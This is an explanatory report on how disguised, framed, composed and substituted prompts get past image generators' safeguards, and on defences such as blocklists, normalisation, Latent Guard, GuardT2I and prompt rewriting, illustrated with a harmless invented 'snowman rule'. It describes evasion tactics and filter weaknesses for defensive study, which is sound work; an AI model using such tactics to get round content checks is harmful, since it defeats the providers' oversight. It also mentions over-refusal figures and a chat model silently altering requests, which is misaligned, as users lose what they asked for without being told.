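# How Disguised, Combined and Substituted Requests Get Past Image Generators' Safeguards, and What Safeguard Designers Learn from Them

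## How image generators work and where their safeguards sit

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. OpenAI's DALL·E and ChatGPT Images, Google's Imagen, Midjourney and the openly released Stable Diffusion are among the best known. Companies that run them as public services set a content policy, which typically bans sexual deepfakes, extremist propaganda and some kinds of graphic violence. They enforce it with software that can refuse a request or withhold a finished picture. Some people try to get past these safeguards to abuse the service, while others do so with the provider's permission to find weaknesses before abusers do.

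OpenAI's users create 4 billion images a week, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). At that rate, a mistake that affects one image in a million affects 4,000 images a week.

### From prompt to picture

A neural network works on numbers, so the service first converts the prompt into numbers. A tokenizer cuts the text into short pieces called tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare or misspelt word is usually split into several. A text encoder, itself a trained network, then assigns each token a vector (a long list of numbers) and adjusts it based on the other tokens, so "bank" gets different numbers next to "river" than next to "loan".

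In a diffusion model these vectors steer the removal of noise. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, a survey of the safety of such models, set out the mathematics. Training begins with real pictures and spoils them step by step:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ε

Here xₜ₋₁ is the picture after the previous step, ε is fresh random noise, and βₜ is a number, fixed in advance, that sets how much noise is added at step t. After enough steps, only noise remains. The network learns to reverse this process by predicting the noise from a noisy picture, the step number and the encoded caption. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and true noise. To generate a new picture, the service starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little of it at each step.

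The text enters through an operation called cross-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Each region of the half-finished picture supplies a query (a row of Q), and each token supplies a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V). The product QKᵀ scores how well each region matches each token. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the vectors, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax turns each region's scores into weights that add up to one. The region then receives the weighted average of the token values. This repeats at every denoising step, so the whole prompt influences the whole picture throughout generation.

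An autoregressive model instead builds the picture as a sequence of pieces, predicting each one from the prompt and the pieces already made, much as a chatbot produces text. OpenAI moved to this design with the image generator in GPT-4o. The *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts the new generator with DALL·E, a diffusion model, and describes it as part of the chat model itself, able to draw on everything that model has learned. The generator can also alter uploaded pictures, which gives a provider a second kind of input to safeguard.

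### Why particular words matter so little

In both designs, the generator receives a set of vectors, which training has tied to what pictures with similar captions look like. Neither design looks up a word and fetches a matching picture, so two prompts with no words in common can lead to nearly the same image. A blocklist, which is a list of words or phrases that trigger a refusal, checks the letters of the prompt instead, so it can refuse one of those prompts and allow the other.

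When OpenAI built an image classifier for DALL·E 3, it labelled the training images by running their prompts through a text filter, assuming that each image would match its prompt. Often the two did not match. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), prompts that the filter flagged as unsafe could still produce safe images, and the resulting wrong labels worsened the classifier's performance.

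Providers worry more about the opposite error. In *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) ran a public contest in which volunteers looked for innocent-seeming prompts that produce unsafe pictures. Human raters and automatic text classifiers both rated the prompt safe in 657 submissions, but human raters judged 64.1% of the resulting pictures unsafe. This percentage doesn't estimate how often the error occurs in ordinary use, because contestants submitted only pictures they already thought harmful. But it does show that both people and classifiers can miss what a picture will contain when they check only the prompt.

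The generator handles meaning loosely, in a way closer to association than to logic. Quaye and colleagues observe that the models in their contest usually ignored negating words, so a request for a winter field without a snowman might well produce an image with a snowman in it.

### Where a provider can stop a request

The rest of this report uses an invented policy, the snowman rule, which forbids the service to draw snowmen. Because snowmen are harmless, the example can show how a tactic works without giving anyone instructions they could misuse. The rule is also short enough to make an ambiguity in real policies easy to see. It could forbid the word "snowman", the object made of snow, or anything a viewer would take for a snowman.

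Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a garden and asks for a snowman on the lawn, and the provider wants to prevent that picture. Before anyone uses the generator, the provider can filter snowmen out of its training data. When the request arrives, the chat model that receives it can decline to call the image tool. A prompt check, meaning any safeguard that judges the request before an image exists, can block it. A check on the uploaded photograph can also block it, because of either what the photograph shows or what the photograph and the instruction would produce together. If the picture is still made, an image check can judge it and withhold it. Afterwards, account monitoring can detect a user who keeps trying.

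OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes nearly this whole sequence for a commercial service. (Images 2.5 dates from September 2026; OpenAI announced its successor, Images 2.6, on 4 November, according to ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026).) The card describes account monitoring in most detail for biological risk, where automated systems and human reviewers look for patterns of misuse and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts they find.

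The safeguards at each point have changed quickly. For DALL·E 3 in 2023, OpenAI used blocklists, text classifiers and image classifiers. In March 2025 it added a safety reasoning model, which reasons about whether a request or image breaks a written policy, and used it to check finished images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, describes the same kind of model checking inputs as well, though ordinary classifiers still screened requests first. In Images 2.5, a language model does that first screening too. OpenAI is moving from matching words towards interpreting a policy, as one would expect given that its word filters kept missing things.

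A safeguard can also change a request instead of refusing it. With DALL·E 3, ChatGPT rewrote the user's text before passing it on, partly to improve the picture and partly to remove forbidden elements such as the names of public figures. OpenAI later trained the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0 to turn adversarial requests into safe ones. Under the snowman rule, such a service might return a picture of a snowy garden without a snowman.

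Each point of control has a drawback. Even filtering the training data, which looks like the cleanest option, can skew what a model draws. OpenAI loosened its broad filters on sexual and violent imagery for DALL·E 3 because they removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which made the model less likely to draw women. Chat refusals have a different drawback, and measuring it requires some terminology.

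### The terms of measurement

Red teaming is authorised testing that tries to make a system break its own rules so that its makers can fix the weakness. The prompts may be identical to those used for abuse, but the authorisation and the repair distinguish the two. OpenAI cautions in the DALL·E 3 system card that red teaming explores what a system can do and is not a comprehensive assessment of its risks.

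An adversarial prompt is a request written to obtain a prohibited image despite the safeguards. A violative image is one that breaks the provider's content policy. An adversarial prompt may produce a harmless image, and violative images can also result from innocent prompts. Early versions of DALL·E 3, for example, occasionally produced suggestive images that users had not asked for.

Recall is the share of violative cases that a safeguard catches. If a test produces 100 violative pictures and the checks stop 90, recall is 90%. The result depends heavily on which cases are counted. For Images 2.0, OpenAI let the model generate pictures from adversarial prompts, had an automatic grader judge each picture by the consensus of ten verdicts, and kept only those that the grader found violative. Recall was the fraction of these cases that the prompt check, the image check or both had flagged. Prompts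 that led to harmless pictures drop out of the calculation, so a service can have modest recall and still show very few violative images if its model seldom makes them. The count also leaves out any violative picture that the grader wrongly passes.

A service that refused everything would have perfect recall, so recall must be weighed against over-refusal, the refusal of requests that the policy allows. Under the snowman rule, refusing to draw a snow-covered hill is an over-refusal. A small gain in safety can bring a large increase in over-refusal. When OpenAI added the chat model's refusals to its other checks for GPT-4o's image generator, the score for avoiding unsafe output on red-team data rose from 95.5% to 97.1%, while the score for not refusing permitted requests fell from 94.1% to 85.6%.

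### Four tactics and the assumptions they break

*TEA* (2026), a paper on concept erasure (changing a trained model so that it no longer draws a given concept), points out that adversarial, indirect or merely paraphrased prompts can bypass built-in safeguards. These prompts vary endlessly on the surface, but they become manageable when sorted by the assumption each one exploits.

| Tactic | What the request does | Under the snowman rule | Assumption it breaks |
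|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised wording | Names the prohibited thing in a form that a filter may not recognise | "Snowman" with a zero for the letter o | Words reveal meaning |
| Benign framing | Places the prohibited thing inside a context that looks legitimate | A snowman for a school book about melting | Context reveals purpose |
| Composition | Combines elements that are each permitted | Three stacked snowballs, a carrot and some coal | Safe parts make a safe whole |
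| Substitution | Asks for something that looks like the prohibited thing or stands for it | The same figure in vanilla ice cream | The policy names everything it forbids |

A disguised request still produces a picture of an ordinary snowman. An image check that recognises snowmen works the same way however the user spelt the word, so this tactic mostly threatens safeguards that check text.

With benign framing, the request openly names the snowman and the image openly shows it. The tactic can work only where a safeguard takes context into account, as real policies often do for good reasons. OpenAI's 2025 addendum generally permits violence in artistic or fictional contexts and allows hateful symbols in critical or educational ones. The snowman rule has no such exception, so a snowman in a physics book still breaks it. If the provider added an exception for schoolbooks, it would have to decide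 whether the schoolbook mentioned in a request exists.

Composition and substitution are easy to confuse because both avoid the forbidden name. In composition, the finished picture is a snowman, but the user has described it part by part. Filtering the training data gives uncertain protection here, because a model that has never seen a snowman may still be able to stack three balls of snow. In substitution, the finished picture shows something else, such as a similar figure made of ice cream. Whether that picture breaks the rule depends on the rule's purpose, and if that purpose was never stated, even a flawless image check has no standard to apply. OpenAI used the term "visual synonyms" for one version of substitution, in which the prompt uses harmless terms for things that look like the prohibited thing. It concluded in 2023 that visual synonyms exposed a weakness of input classifiers and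 called for several layers of mitigation.

Quaye and colleagues had already used similar categories when they asked their contestants to label the strategy behind each submission. The options included coded language or symbols (9.8% of submissions), an unsafe combination of safe concepts (10.9%) and visual similarity between harmless and sensitive terms (14.0%). Benign framing had no label of its own. Contestants chose "no concrete attack" about half the time, which fits a contest about failures that are hard to explain.

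Five trained raters then labelled the same material, and their labels differed enough from the contestants' to be a reason not to read much into such percentages. Contestants had marked 164 submissions as unsafe combinations, but three or more raters agreed on that label in only one case. For coded language, the count rose from 147 under the contestants' labels to 336 under the raters'. A single prompt can use several tactics at once, and people who see only the prompt and the picture have to guess what its author intended. The assumptions in the table are more reliable than the labels, because a safeguard's designer can test whether a check relies on one of them without knowing any user's intent.

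### Attacks of a different kind

All four tactics need only a text box, or a text box and an upload button. Wei and colleagues call this a black-box setting, in which the attacker sees the finished images but has no access to the model's parameters or design. In their grey-box setting, the attacker can also extract the intermediate results of the denoising steps. In a white-box setting, the attacker has everything, including the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. This is normal with openly published models, which users can run on their own machines without a hosted service's checks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, also classifies attacks by the attacker's access and knowledge, and treats direct prompting separately from attacks such as poisoning the training data. A white-box result is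 weak evidence of how well a hosted service resists someone who can only type.

A prompt can evade a safeguard only if one exists. Quaye and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the safety filter of Stable Diffusion 1.4 blocked sexual content but did not cover violence, so a plain request could produce a violent picture. Their own contest used other versions of Stable Diffusion alongside DALL·E 2, and some of its violent images may also reflect a lack of filtering for violence. A provider without such a check has to build one before it can usefully ask how people get around it.

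## Disguised wording: altered spelling, codes and other languages

Obfuscation means changing the form of a request so that the generator can still interpret it. Under the snowman rule, a user might type "sn0wman", spell the word backwards, or ask for a "Schneemann", German for snowman. The disguise works only if the generator can interpret it and the prompt check can't. If neither can, the user gets a picture of something else, and if both can, the service refuses.

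A provider can therefore make a prompt check less effective by replacing the image generator, even if the check itself stays the same. The small text encoder in early versions of Stable Diffusion probably can't interpret "namwons". A generator that is part of a chat model may well recognize it as "snowman" in reverse, because the chat model has learned a lot about spelling. If a provider replaced the first generator with the second, users could disguise words by reversing them.

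### Matching letters

The simplest defence is a blocklist that checks prompts for exact matches. If "snowman" is on the list, the service refuses any prompt that contains those seven letters in a row, but it allows "sn0wman" and the ordinary plural, "snowmen".

*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) measured how much less accurate such a list becomes when the wording changes. The list it tested held 578 harmful concepts. About half the prompts in each test were safe, so a filter that allowed everything would have been right about 50% of the time. The list was right 80.5% of the time when the unsafe prompts contained a listed term, 54.9% when a synonym replaced the term, and 58.7% when the replacement was apparent nonsense that the generator's text encoder treats as equivalent to the term.

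Blocklists are still useful because they need almost no computing power and catch people who ask openly. Liu and colleagues recommend one as the first stage of a service's defences, ahead of their own more elaborate check. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark of risky prompts, reports that a keyword filter beat a learned text classifier and two image classifiers. But the benchmark's developers built the filter specifically for it, so the result is weak evidence of how well the filter would work on other prompts.

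A provider can help a blocklist catch more altered spellings by normalising the text first, which means converting different forms of a character into one standard form. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character in the world's writing systems, contains many variants of the Latin letters, such as the extra-wide ones used alongside Chinese and Japanese characters. Unicode's compatibility normalisation turns these variants into ordinary letters. It doesn't change the Cyrillic "о", which is a different letter that looks like the Latin one, but Unicode publishes a separate table of such look-alikes. Digits that stand in for letters also need rules, and the check has to try more than one reading of some of them, since a 1 can represent an i or an l. The check should make all these changes on a copy of the prompt, because changing the original would garble a request in Russian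 or alter the number of candles on a cake.

Normalisation handles only the changes that somebody has listed in advance. Approximate matching can catch others. It usually relies on edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one word into another. An algorithm builds it up from shorter pieces:

D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

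D(i, j) is the distance between the first i letters of one word and the first j letters of the other. The three options are deleting a letter, inserting one, and pairing the two current letters. c is 0 if the paired letters match and 1 if they don't.

"Sn0wman", with a zero for the o, is one edit from "snowman", but so is the innocent word "showman". A check that refuses any word within one edit of "snowman" therefore refuses both, while one that refuses only exact matches allows both. The table compares the three methods, assuming that normalisation includes a rule turning zeros into o's.

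| Word in the prompt | Exact match | Exact match after normalisation | Within one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| snowman | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| sn0wman | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| snowmen | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| showman | Allow | Allow | Refuse (wrongly) |
| Schneemann | Allow | Allow | Allow |

Even with only the 26 letters of the English alphabet, 383 strings lie one edit away from "snowman". Hardly any are English words, so the provider could exempt dictionary words, which would allow "showman". But this would also let "snowmen" through again, and would still block surnames and brand names that happen to be close to a forbidden word. The provider could also count some replacements as smaller edits than others, say 0.1 for swapping an o with a zero and 1 for swapping an n with an h. That separates "sn0wman" from "showman", but it again requires someone to supply a list of look-alikes.

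The German word "Schneemann" is five edits from "snowman", so a spelling check loose enough to catch it would also refuse "snow" and "woman", which are each only three edits from "snowman". A check has to work on meaning to recognise a translation.

### Latent Guard: comparing a prompt with forbidden concepts

Two checks from 2024 are designed to interpret a prompt as the generator does, starting from the vectors that its text encoder produces. One of them, Latent Guard, still uses a blocklist but matches prompts to it by meaning instead of spelling.

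Comparing the raw vectors works badly. When Liu and colleagues tried two standard measures of text similarity, accuracy was only about 63%, even on prompts that contained the listed term. The other words in the prompt reduce its similarity to the term. For example, much of the meaning of "a snowman beside a red barn at sunset" concerns the barn and the sunset, so the sentence as a whole isn't very close to "snowman".

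Latent Guard adds a small trained component on top of the encoder to pick out the relevant words. For each forbidden concept, a language model writes prompts that contain it, then rewrites each one as a safe version without the concept. For the snowman rule, a pair might be "a snowman in a scarf waves from the garden" and "a child in a scarf waves from the garden".

The unchanged encoder converts both the concept and the prompt into vectors. The added component then applies cross-attention, which diffusion models also use to connect text to pictures. Here the query comes from the concept, and the keys and values come from the words of the prompt, so the component can give "snowman" a large weight and "scarf" a small one. Training pulls the resulting vector towards the concept's vector when the prompt contains the concept, and pushes it away when the prompt is the safe twin or is unrelated.

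In use, the check repeats the comparison for every concept on the list. It measures the cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and grows as the angle between them widens. If the distance to any concept falls below a fixed threshold, the service refuses the prompt. The provider can add "snowman" to the list without retraining anything, which an ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier doesn't allow.

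On the same three tests as the blocklist, Latent Guard scored 86.8% for explicit terms, 82.8% for synonyms and 82.9% for disguised nonsense. Its scores hardly changed for 145 concepts that were not in its training data. A language model with 7 billion parameters scored higher on the nonsense, at 86.7%, but lower on the other two tests. It also took 0.383 seconds per prompt, compared with about a millisecond for Latent Guard.

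The safe twins mattered a great deal in training. Liu and colleagues also reported AUROC, the chance that a check gives a randomly chosen unsafe prompt a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On synonyms, AUROC fell from 91.4% to 60.7% when safe prompts were left out of training. Latent Guard also depends on its list. Recognising meaning lets each entry cover more wordings, but somebody still has to think of the entry. On an outside collection of prompts, accuracy fell from 79.4% with the full list to 54.8% with a tenth of it.

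### GuardT2I: turning the vectors back into words

*GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) translates a prompt's vectors back into plain language and examines the result. An adversarial prompt may look like gibberish to a person, but its vectors must carry the forbidden meaning to produce a forbidden picture.

To build the translator, Yang and colleagues took a language model and added cross-attention layers that receive the encoder's output, e. They trained it on 10 million image captions. For each caption, the model saw e and learned to reproduce the caption's words y₁, y₂ and so on, by minimising

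L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, e)

This quantity is small when the model gives high probability to each correct next word. Some of the captions were explicit, so the model learned the vocabulary for describing forbidden pictures and needed no examples of attacks.

GuardT2I then applies two tests to the reconstructed sentence. The first checks for words on a short blocklist, which had 25 entries in the experiments. The second measures how similar the sentence is to what the user typed. A request for a red barn comes back as the same request, so it passes the similarity test. If a string of nonsense comes back as "a snowman on a lawn", it fails both tests because the sentence contains a listed word and doesn't resemble the original.

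Most of the detection performance comes from the second test. Across four collections of adversarial prompts, the word list alone had an average AUROC of 59.7%, the similarity test alone 94.6%, and the two together 95.6%. However, the similarity test detects disguise rather than harm. A plain request for a snowman comes back almost unchanged, so only the word list can stop it. A harmless prompt full of rare technical terms may come back altered and be refused, and Yang and colleagues report such false alarms.

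GuardT2I's average AUROC over six collections was 96.8%, which was strong for the time, against 91.5% for OpenAI's moderation tool. With the threshold set to refuse 5% of harmless prompts, an average of 11.7% of attempts to obtain sexual images succeeded. Catching 95% of adversarial prompts meant refusing an average of 19.3% of harmless ones. Even attackers who knew exactly how GuardT2I worked succeeded in no more than 24% of attempts. The check added no waiting time because it ran alongside the generator and finished in a fraction of a second.

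### How the two checks fared in later tests

Other researchers found both checks considerably weaker. *AEIOU* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested them on a mixture of openly unsafe, adversarial and harmless prompts. Latent Guard caught 50.2% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 14.0% of the harmless ones. GuardT2I caught 71.0% and wrongly flagged 7.8%. Latent Guard caught 97% of abusive text from the forum 4chan but only 25% of milder prompts by users of an image site, which fits a method that looks for named concepts. Its lowest detection rate was 24%, on prompts from one of the attack programs.

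*SafeGuider* (2025) reports worse results for GuardT2I. The check missed between 0.8% and 33.7% of adversarial prompts, depending on the collection. It also refused 47.7% of harmless captions from COCO, a set of captioned photographs, and 72.8% from another source, which is too many for a public service. Wang and colleagues also drew their harmless prompts from COCO but found that GuardT2I refused only 7.8%, so a difference in prompts can hardly explain the gap. More likely, the two teams set GuardT2I's threshold differently. Wang and colleagues had also removed captions with sensitive words, so their test left out the harmless prompts that are hardest for any check to judge correctly.

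Both retests come from papers promoting a rival method, and each reports near-perfect results for its own. Wang and colleagues' AEIOU, which inspects the encoder's internal attention heads, caught 98.3% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged under 1% of harmless ones. SafeGuider, which classifies the vector of the end-of-text marker, missed at most 5.5% of unsafe prompts and also wrongly flagged under 1% of harmless ones.

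These high scores may partly reflect differences in writing style. In both studies the harmless examples were mostly image captions, while many of the unsafe ones were prompts that users or attack programs had written for image generators, so a classifier can score well partly by telling captions from prompts. Latent Guard used safe twins as a precaution against this shortcut, which may be one reason its own reported scores look modest. Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts overlap heavily in the encoder's final summary of a text, whereas SafeGuider reports that they form clean clusters in essentially the same vector. A difference in the style of the examples could produce such clusters.

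The retests leave the underlying idea intact, since the rivals also use the generator's own text representation. *InGuard* (September 2026) uses it too, sorting prompts by risk. It blocks the worst, steers doubtful ones towards a safe picture, and lets the rest through while checking the image as it forms. Its developers report a safety rate of 97.9–98.8% on five openly available generators, and say it disturbed harmless requests 57.5–73.5% less than a separate guard model did.

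### Rewriting the prompt

SafeGuider and InGuard can alter a risky request instead of refusing it. DALL·E 3 used a simpler version of this, in which ChatGPT rewrote requests and the generator received only the rewritten text.

This rewriting is a good defence against obfuscation. If the chat model recognises "sn0wman", it can leave the figure out or write "snowman" in normal spelling, which the next filter can catch. If it doesn't recognise the word, it can't pass on the meaning unless it copies the odd spelling. A filter placed after the rewriting checks the same text that the generator receives, and most disguises that depended on the original letters are gone by then.

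OpenAI used prompt rewriting alongside refusals, a longer blocklist and an image classifier to keep public figures out of DALL·E 3's pictures. One rewrite replaced a basketball star's name with "a professional basketball player". OpenAI then tested 500 prompts from an early trial that were likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them and the image component refused 29.0%. Only 0.7% produced a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% produced a picture without one. The test doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting, but it does show that a service can often return a useful picture for a prompt that a filter would have blocked.

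When a chat model rewrites prompts, users don't always get what they asked for. OpenAI acknowledges that rewriting can change a prompt's meaning and introduce biases of its own. In one example, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man in a park changed the blurred scenery behind him as well as the man. In another, ChatGPT added two human onlookers to a request about tiny potato kings, because it had instructions to describe people in more varied ways and applied them to a picture that needed no people. Under the snowman rule, a chat model might take "a showman in the snow" for a typing error and remove the performer without telling the user.

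More rewriting can also add delay. When OpenAI had a second language model revise the first one's output, a score for compliance with its guidelines on depicting people rose from 64.0 to 77.1. OpenAI launched without the second model after weighing performance against response time and user experience.

### Covering every language the generator knows

According to Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda*, researchers found in January 2026 that commercial image tools refused all 240 plain English requests for misleading political pictures but let through up to 86% when the requests were disguised.

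Language coverage is a large part of this problem. A generator learns from captions and other text in many languages, often without anyone choosing which ones, but the provider has to build the check's coverage deliberately. If the generator can draw a snowman from a request in some language and the check can't recognise that request, the rule isn't enforced in that language.

Translating a blocklist is difficult partly because one word can need several entries. German needs both "Schneemann" and the plural "Schneemänner", and Finnish needs far more entries for the same figure because its nouns have different endings for more than a dozen grammatical cases. The same spelling can also mean different things in different languages. "Gift" is German for poison, so a filter using a German list of dangerous substances would block English requests for birthday gifts unless it first identified the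 language.

Checks on meaning have an advantage with other languages, because a multilingual encoder should place "Schneemann" near "snowman". But Latent Guard's added component was trained on English prompts, so a provider would have to test whether it picks out the right word in a German or Thai prompt. Safety reasoning models would need testing too, even if they can read many languages.

The provider could instead translate every prompt into one language and check the translation. The generator should receive the translation too, because if it works from the original prompt, any translation error could let a prohibited request past the check. In the political-image study, as Help Net Security describes it, translating each prompt into the language most closely tied to its subject cut the attack's success rate to about 14–18%. A strict instruction to the system stopped every attempt, but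 in some cases it also made the system refuse every harmless political request in the test.

Providers also need to measure recall separately for each language, because an average can hide a weakness in one of them. Suppose a check catches 98% of violative prompts in English but 40% in another language, and 95% of the test prompts are in English. Overall recall is 95.1%, but someone who has discovered the weaker language will use it every time, and the check will catch only 40% of that person's violative prompts.

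## Harmless-looking context: when the setting of a request changes the verdict

In benign framing, a user openly asks for a snowman but adds a legitimate-looking context, such as saying the picture will illustrate a museum catalogue. A prompt check then has to determine whether that context makes the picture acceptable.

A medical, news, historical or artistic context can justify a picture that a provider would otherwise refuse. A curator who needs such a picture for a catalogue has a fair claim to it, and the framing is an attack only if the user invented the catalogue as cover. Safeguards also have to deal with users who get a prohibited image without wanting one. If snowmen were prohibited, for example, someone who asked for a garden in winter might still get one. An image check can't distinguish that snowman from one that somebody obtained with a false story.

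### Nudity and suggestive images in early DALL·E 3

In a few edge cases, early versions of DALL·E 3 produced images that broke OpenAI's content policy, such as nudity in a medical context. OpenAI used these cases to improve the system. It didn't report how many there were, or whether the users wanted medical illustrations or had chosen the medical setting as a pretext, so the cases aren't evidence that people were exploiting medical contexts.

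An unsolicited violative image is one that breaks the policy even though the user neither asked for nor hinted at anything forbidden. Early DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive pictures this way. Even a prompt about a picnic in a park could lead to one, and the problem was most noticeable in pictures of women. OpenAI distinguishes prompts that lead to these images unintentionally from harmless-sounding ones that users write to get a racy picture. They differ in the user's intent, which a prompt check can't determine from the wording.

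OpenAI therefore started from the finished picture. When an image classifier flagged one as racy, the service ran the same prompt again with classifier guidance, a technique that uses a classifier's judgement to steer the removal of noise. In the standard form of the technique, steering away from racy pictures means replacing the predicted noise ε̂ with

ε̃ = ε̂ + w · ∇ log p(racy | xₜ)

Here p(racy | xₜ) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the half-finished picture xₜ is racy. The term ∇ log p is the direction in which changing the picture would raise that estimate fastest, and w sets the strength of the steering. Adding this direction to the predicted noise makes the model remove it along with the noise. OpenAI calls its algorithm bespoke, so the details may differ.

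The launch version produced unsolicited images of this kind 0.7% of the time on a set of prompts that tended to provoke them. OpenAI didn't publish the earlier rate, so the size of the improvement is unknown. But steering treats an innocent user better than a refusal does, because she still gets the picnic image she asked for. A provider that suspends accounts for repeated violations should probably not count images the user didn't ask for.

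### Why an unverifiable context is a problem

Some contexts justify an image that the policy would otherwise forbid, but the provider usually can't verify the context a user describes. If the provider trusts stated purposes, people can get forbidden images by inventing a purpose, but ignoring stated purposes means refusing people with legitimate ones, such as a curator.

Context can justify an image, even though anyone can copy the image out of that context, as they could copy the curator's snowman out of the catalogue. This is a good reason for caution with images that do harm wherever they appear, but the harm many images do depends on the setting. OpenAI's head of model behaviour argued in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that swastikas also appear in educational and cultural contexts, and that banning them completely could erase meaningful conversations. OpenAI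 chose to work on better ways of detecting harmful uses.

The claim about verification needs some qualification too, because an unverified statement can still be evidence. How much it tells the provider depends on how many dishonest users make it:

odds of honesty after the claim = odds before × P(claim | honest) / P(claim | dishonest)

Suppose 1,000 people ask for a snowman, and 900 of them want it for a museum and say so. If only 10 of the other 100 think to make the same claim falsely, 98.9% of the people who mention a museum are honest. Once all 100 do, the figure falls to 90%, which is what the provider would have assumed without reading the claim. Anyone can easily make the claim, so an exception based on it loses its value as a filter when word spreads.

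A declared bad purpose is easier to believe than a good one, since hardly anyone would invent it. OpenAI's text models follow a policy that reflects this difference. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a model should refuse a user who states a clear intent to cause harm, even if it could give the same information to somebody else.

Yuan and colleagues also show how a model that judges intent can go wrong. They sent OpenAI's o3, a text model trained to refuse harmful requests, two prompts seeking the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model fully answered the prompt that sounded like an engineering exercise but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious, even though the details would have been equally useful to an attacker either way. A single pair of prompts can't show how often this happens.

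OpenAI deliberately accepts some of this inconsistency. Under its *Model Spec* (2025), its rules for model behavior, a model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should describe common shoplifting methods to a shopkeeper who wants to prevent it. OpenAI concedes that this isn't ideal. It treats any abuse of the answer as misuse by the user and may take action against the account. For images, that remedy works only if the provider finds out what happened to the picture after the user downloaded it.

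Whether to accept the risk depends on what is at stake. If p is the chance that a user is lying, B the benefit of serving an honest user and H the harm of serving a dishonest one, drawing the picture is worthwhile on average when

(1 − p) · B > p · H

If p is 10%, an exception is justified only when the harm is less than nine times the benefit. If p is 1%, the harm can be up to 99 times the benefit, but some harms are far larger than that. The same uncertainty about users can therefore justify an exception for one kind of content and a flat ban for another.

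Under its Model Spec, OpenAI bans sexual content involving minors in every circumstance. For "restricted" content, such as detailed instructions for making weapons, it makes no exception for informational or historical purposes, though a model may sometimes transform restricted material that the user has supplied. The February 2025 version also had a "sensitive" class, including erotica and gore, which models could produce in appropriate contexts, according to the blogger thezvi's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

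### What providers' published exceptions allow

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) ends its list of bans with a general exception. Google "may make exceptions" on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms. The word "may" leaves the decision with Google, so a curator can't tell in advance whether her picture qualifies.

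The policy's original wording, which 9to5Google (2023) reported in March, was narrower but firmer. It excluded content created for scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purposes from the ban on sexually explicit content. A documentary picture of that kind didn't break the rule, whereas now Google has to make an exception for it. The practical difference may be small, since Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says that the revision introduced no new policies and didn't change enforcement. It also lists journalistic uses among the exceptions, although the policy itself mentions only "documentary" ones.

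Google also builds context into some definitions. Its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* say that Gemini shouldn't depict "gratuitous" violence, and nobody can judge whether violence is gratuitous without some idea of what the picture is for. According to the guidelines, the factors Google considers include educational, documentary, artistic and scientific applications.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, contain no general exception for education, art or news. Many of the bans concern what a user does with the service, such as promoting self-harm or harassing somebody, so a history teacher's picture of a terrorist attack may not fall under them. OpenAI can grant specific partners exceptions to the bans after reviewing the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitment to comply. Each exception applies only to the approved partner, use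 and conditions.

OpenAI treats context more generously in the rules for its models, such as the 2025 provision, mentioned earlier, that allows hateful symbols in critical or educational settings. A curator who read only the usage policies wouldn't learn of it. Google tells users that context can excuse an image but doesn't promise that it will. OpenAI makes a firmer promise, but to a much smaller group.

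### Three snowmen and five ways to decide

To compare possible answers to the problem, suppose the provider adds an exception to the snowman rule for education and public safety. It then receives three honest requests:

- A museum wants a plain picture of a snowman for its catalogue, where a printed caption will explain the history. The provider has already approved the museum as a partner.
- An author wants a snowman who comes to life for a children's story. The story is entertainment, which the exception doesn't cover.
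- A volunteer at a skating club, who has no special approval, wants a leaflet showing a snowman on a frozen pond, with cracks in the ice and a large warning sign.

| How the provider decides | Museum catalogue | Children's story | Safety leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the stated purpose | Draw | Refuse | Draw |
| Judge the finished image alone | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Accept only context visible in the image | Refuse | Refuse | Draw |
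| Verify certain users | Draw | Refuse | Refuse |
| Offer a safe version | Draw a snowy garden | Draw a penguin who comes to life | Draw cracked ice and the sign |

Trusting the stated purpose gives the verdicts the exception was meant to give, but only because all three users are honest. The author could get her snowman by adding that the story teaches children to read, which may be true.

Judging the finished image alone makes false stories useless, because the only test is whether the image contains a snowman. But this also ignores any context that could justify the image, so the museum and the skating club can't get their pictures either. The provider could relax the rule until all three pictures pass, but then anyone could have a snowman. OpenAI doesn't rely on this approach alone. In the card for Images 2.5, OpenAI says it trained the safety reasoning model to reason about a prompt's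 intent as well as content policies.

If the provider accepts only context that is visible in the image, it doesn't have to trust the user. It can check whether the warning sign is there, and other people who come across the picture will see the sign too. However, a user can crop the sign out later. The approach also fails the museum, whose explanation is in a caption that the image check doesn't cover. The museum could put the caption inside the picture, but a dishonest user could do the same.

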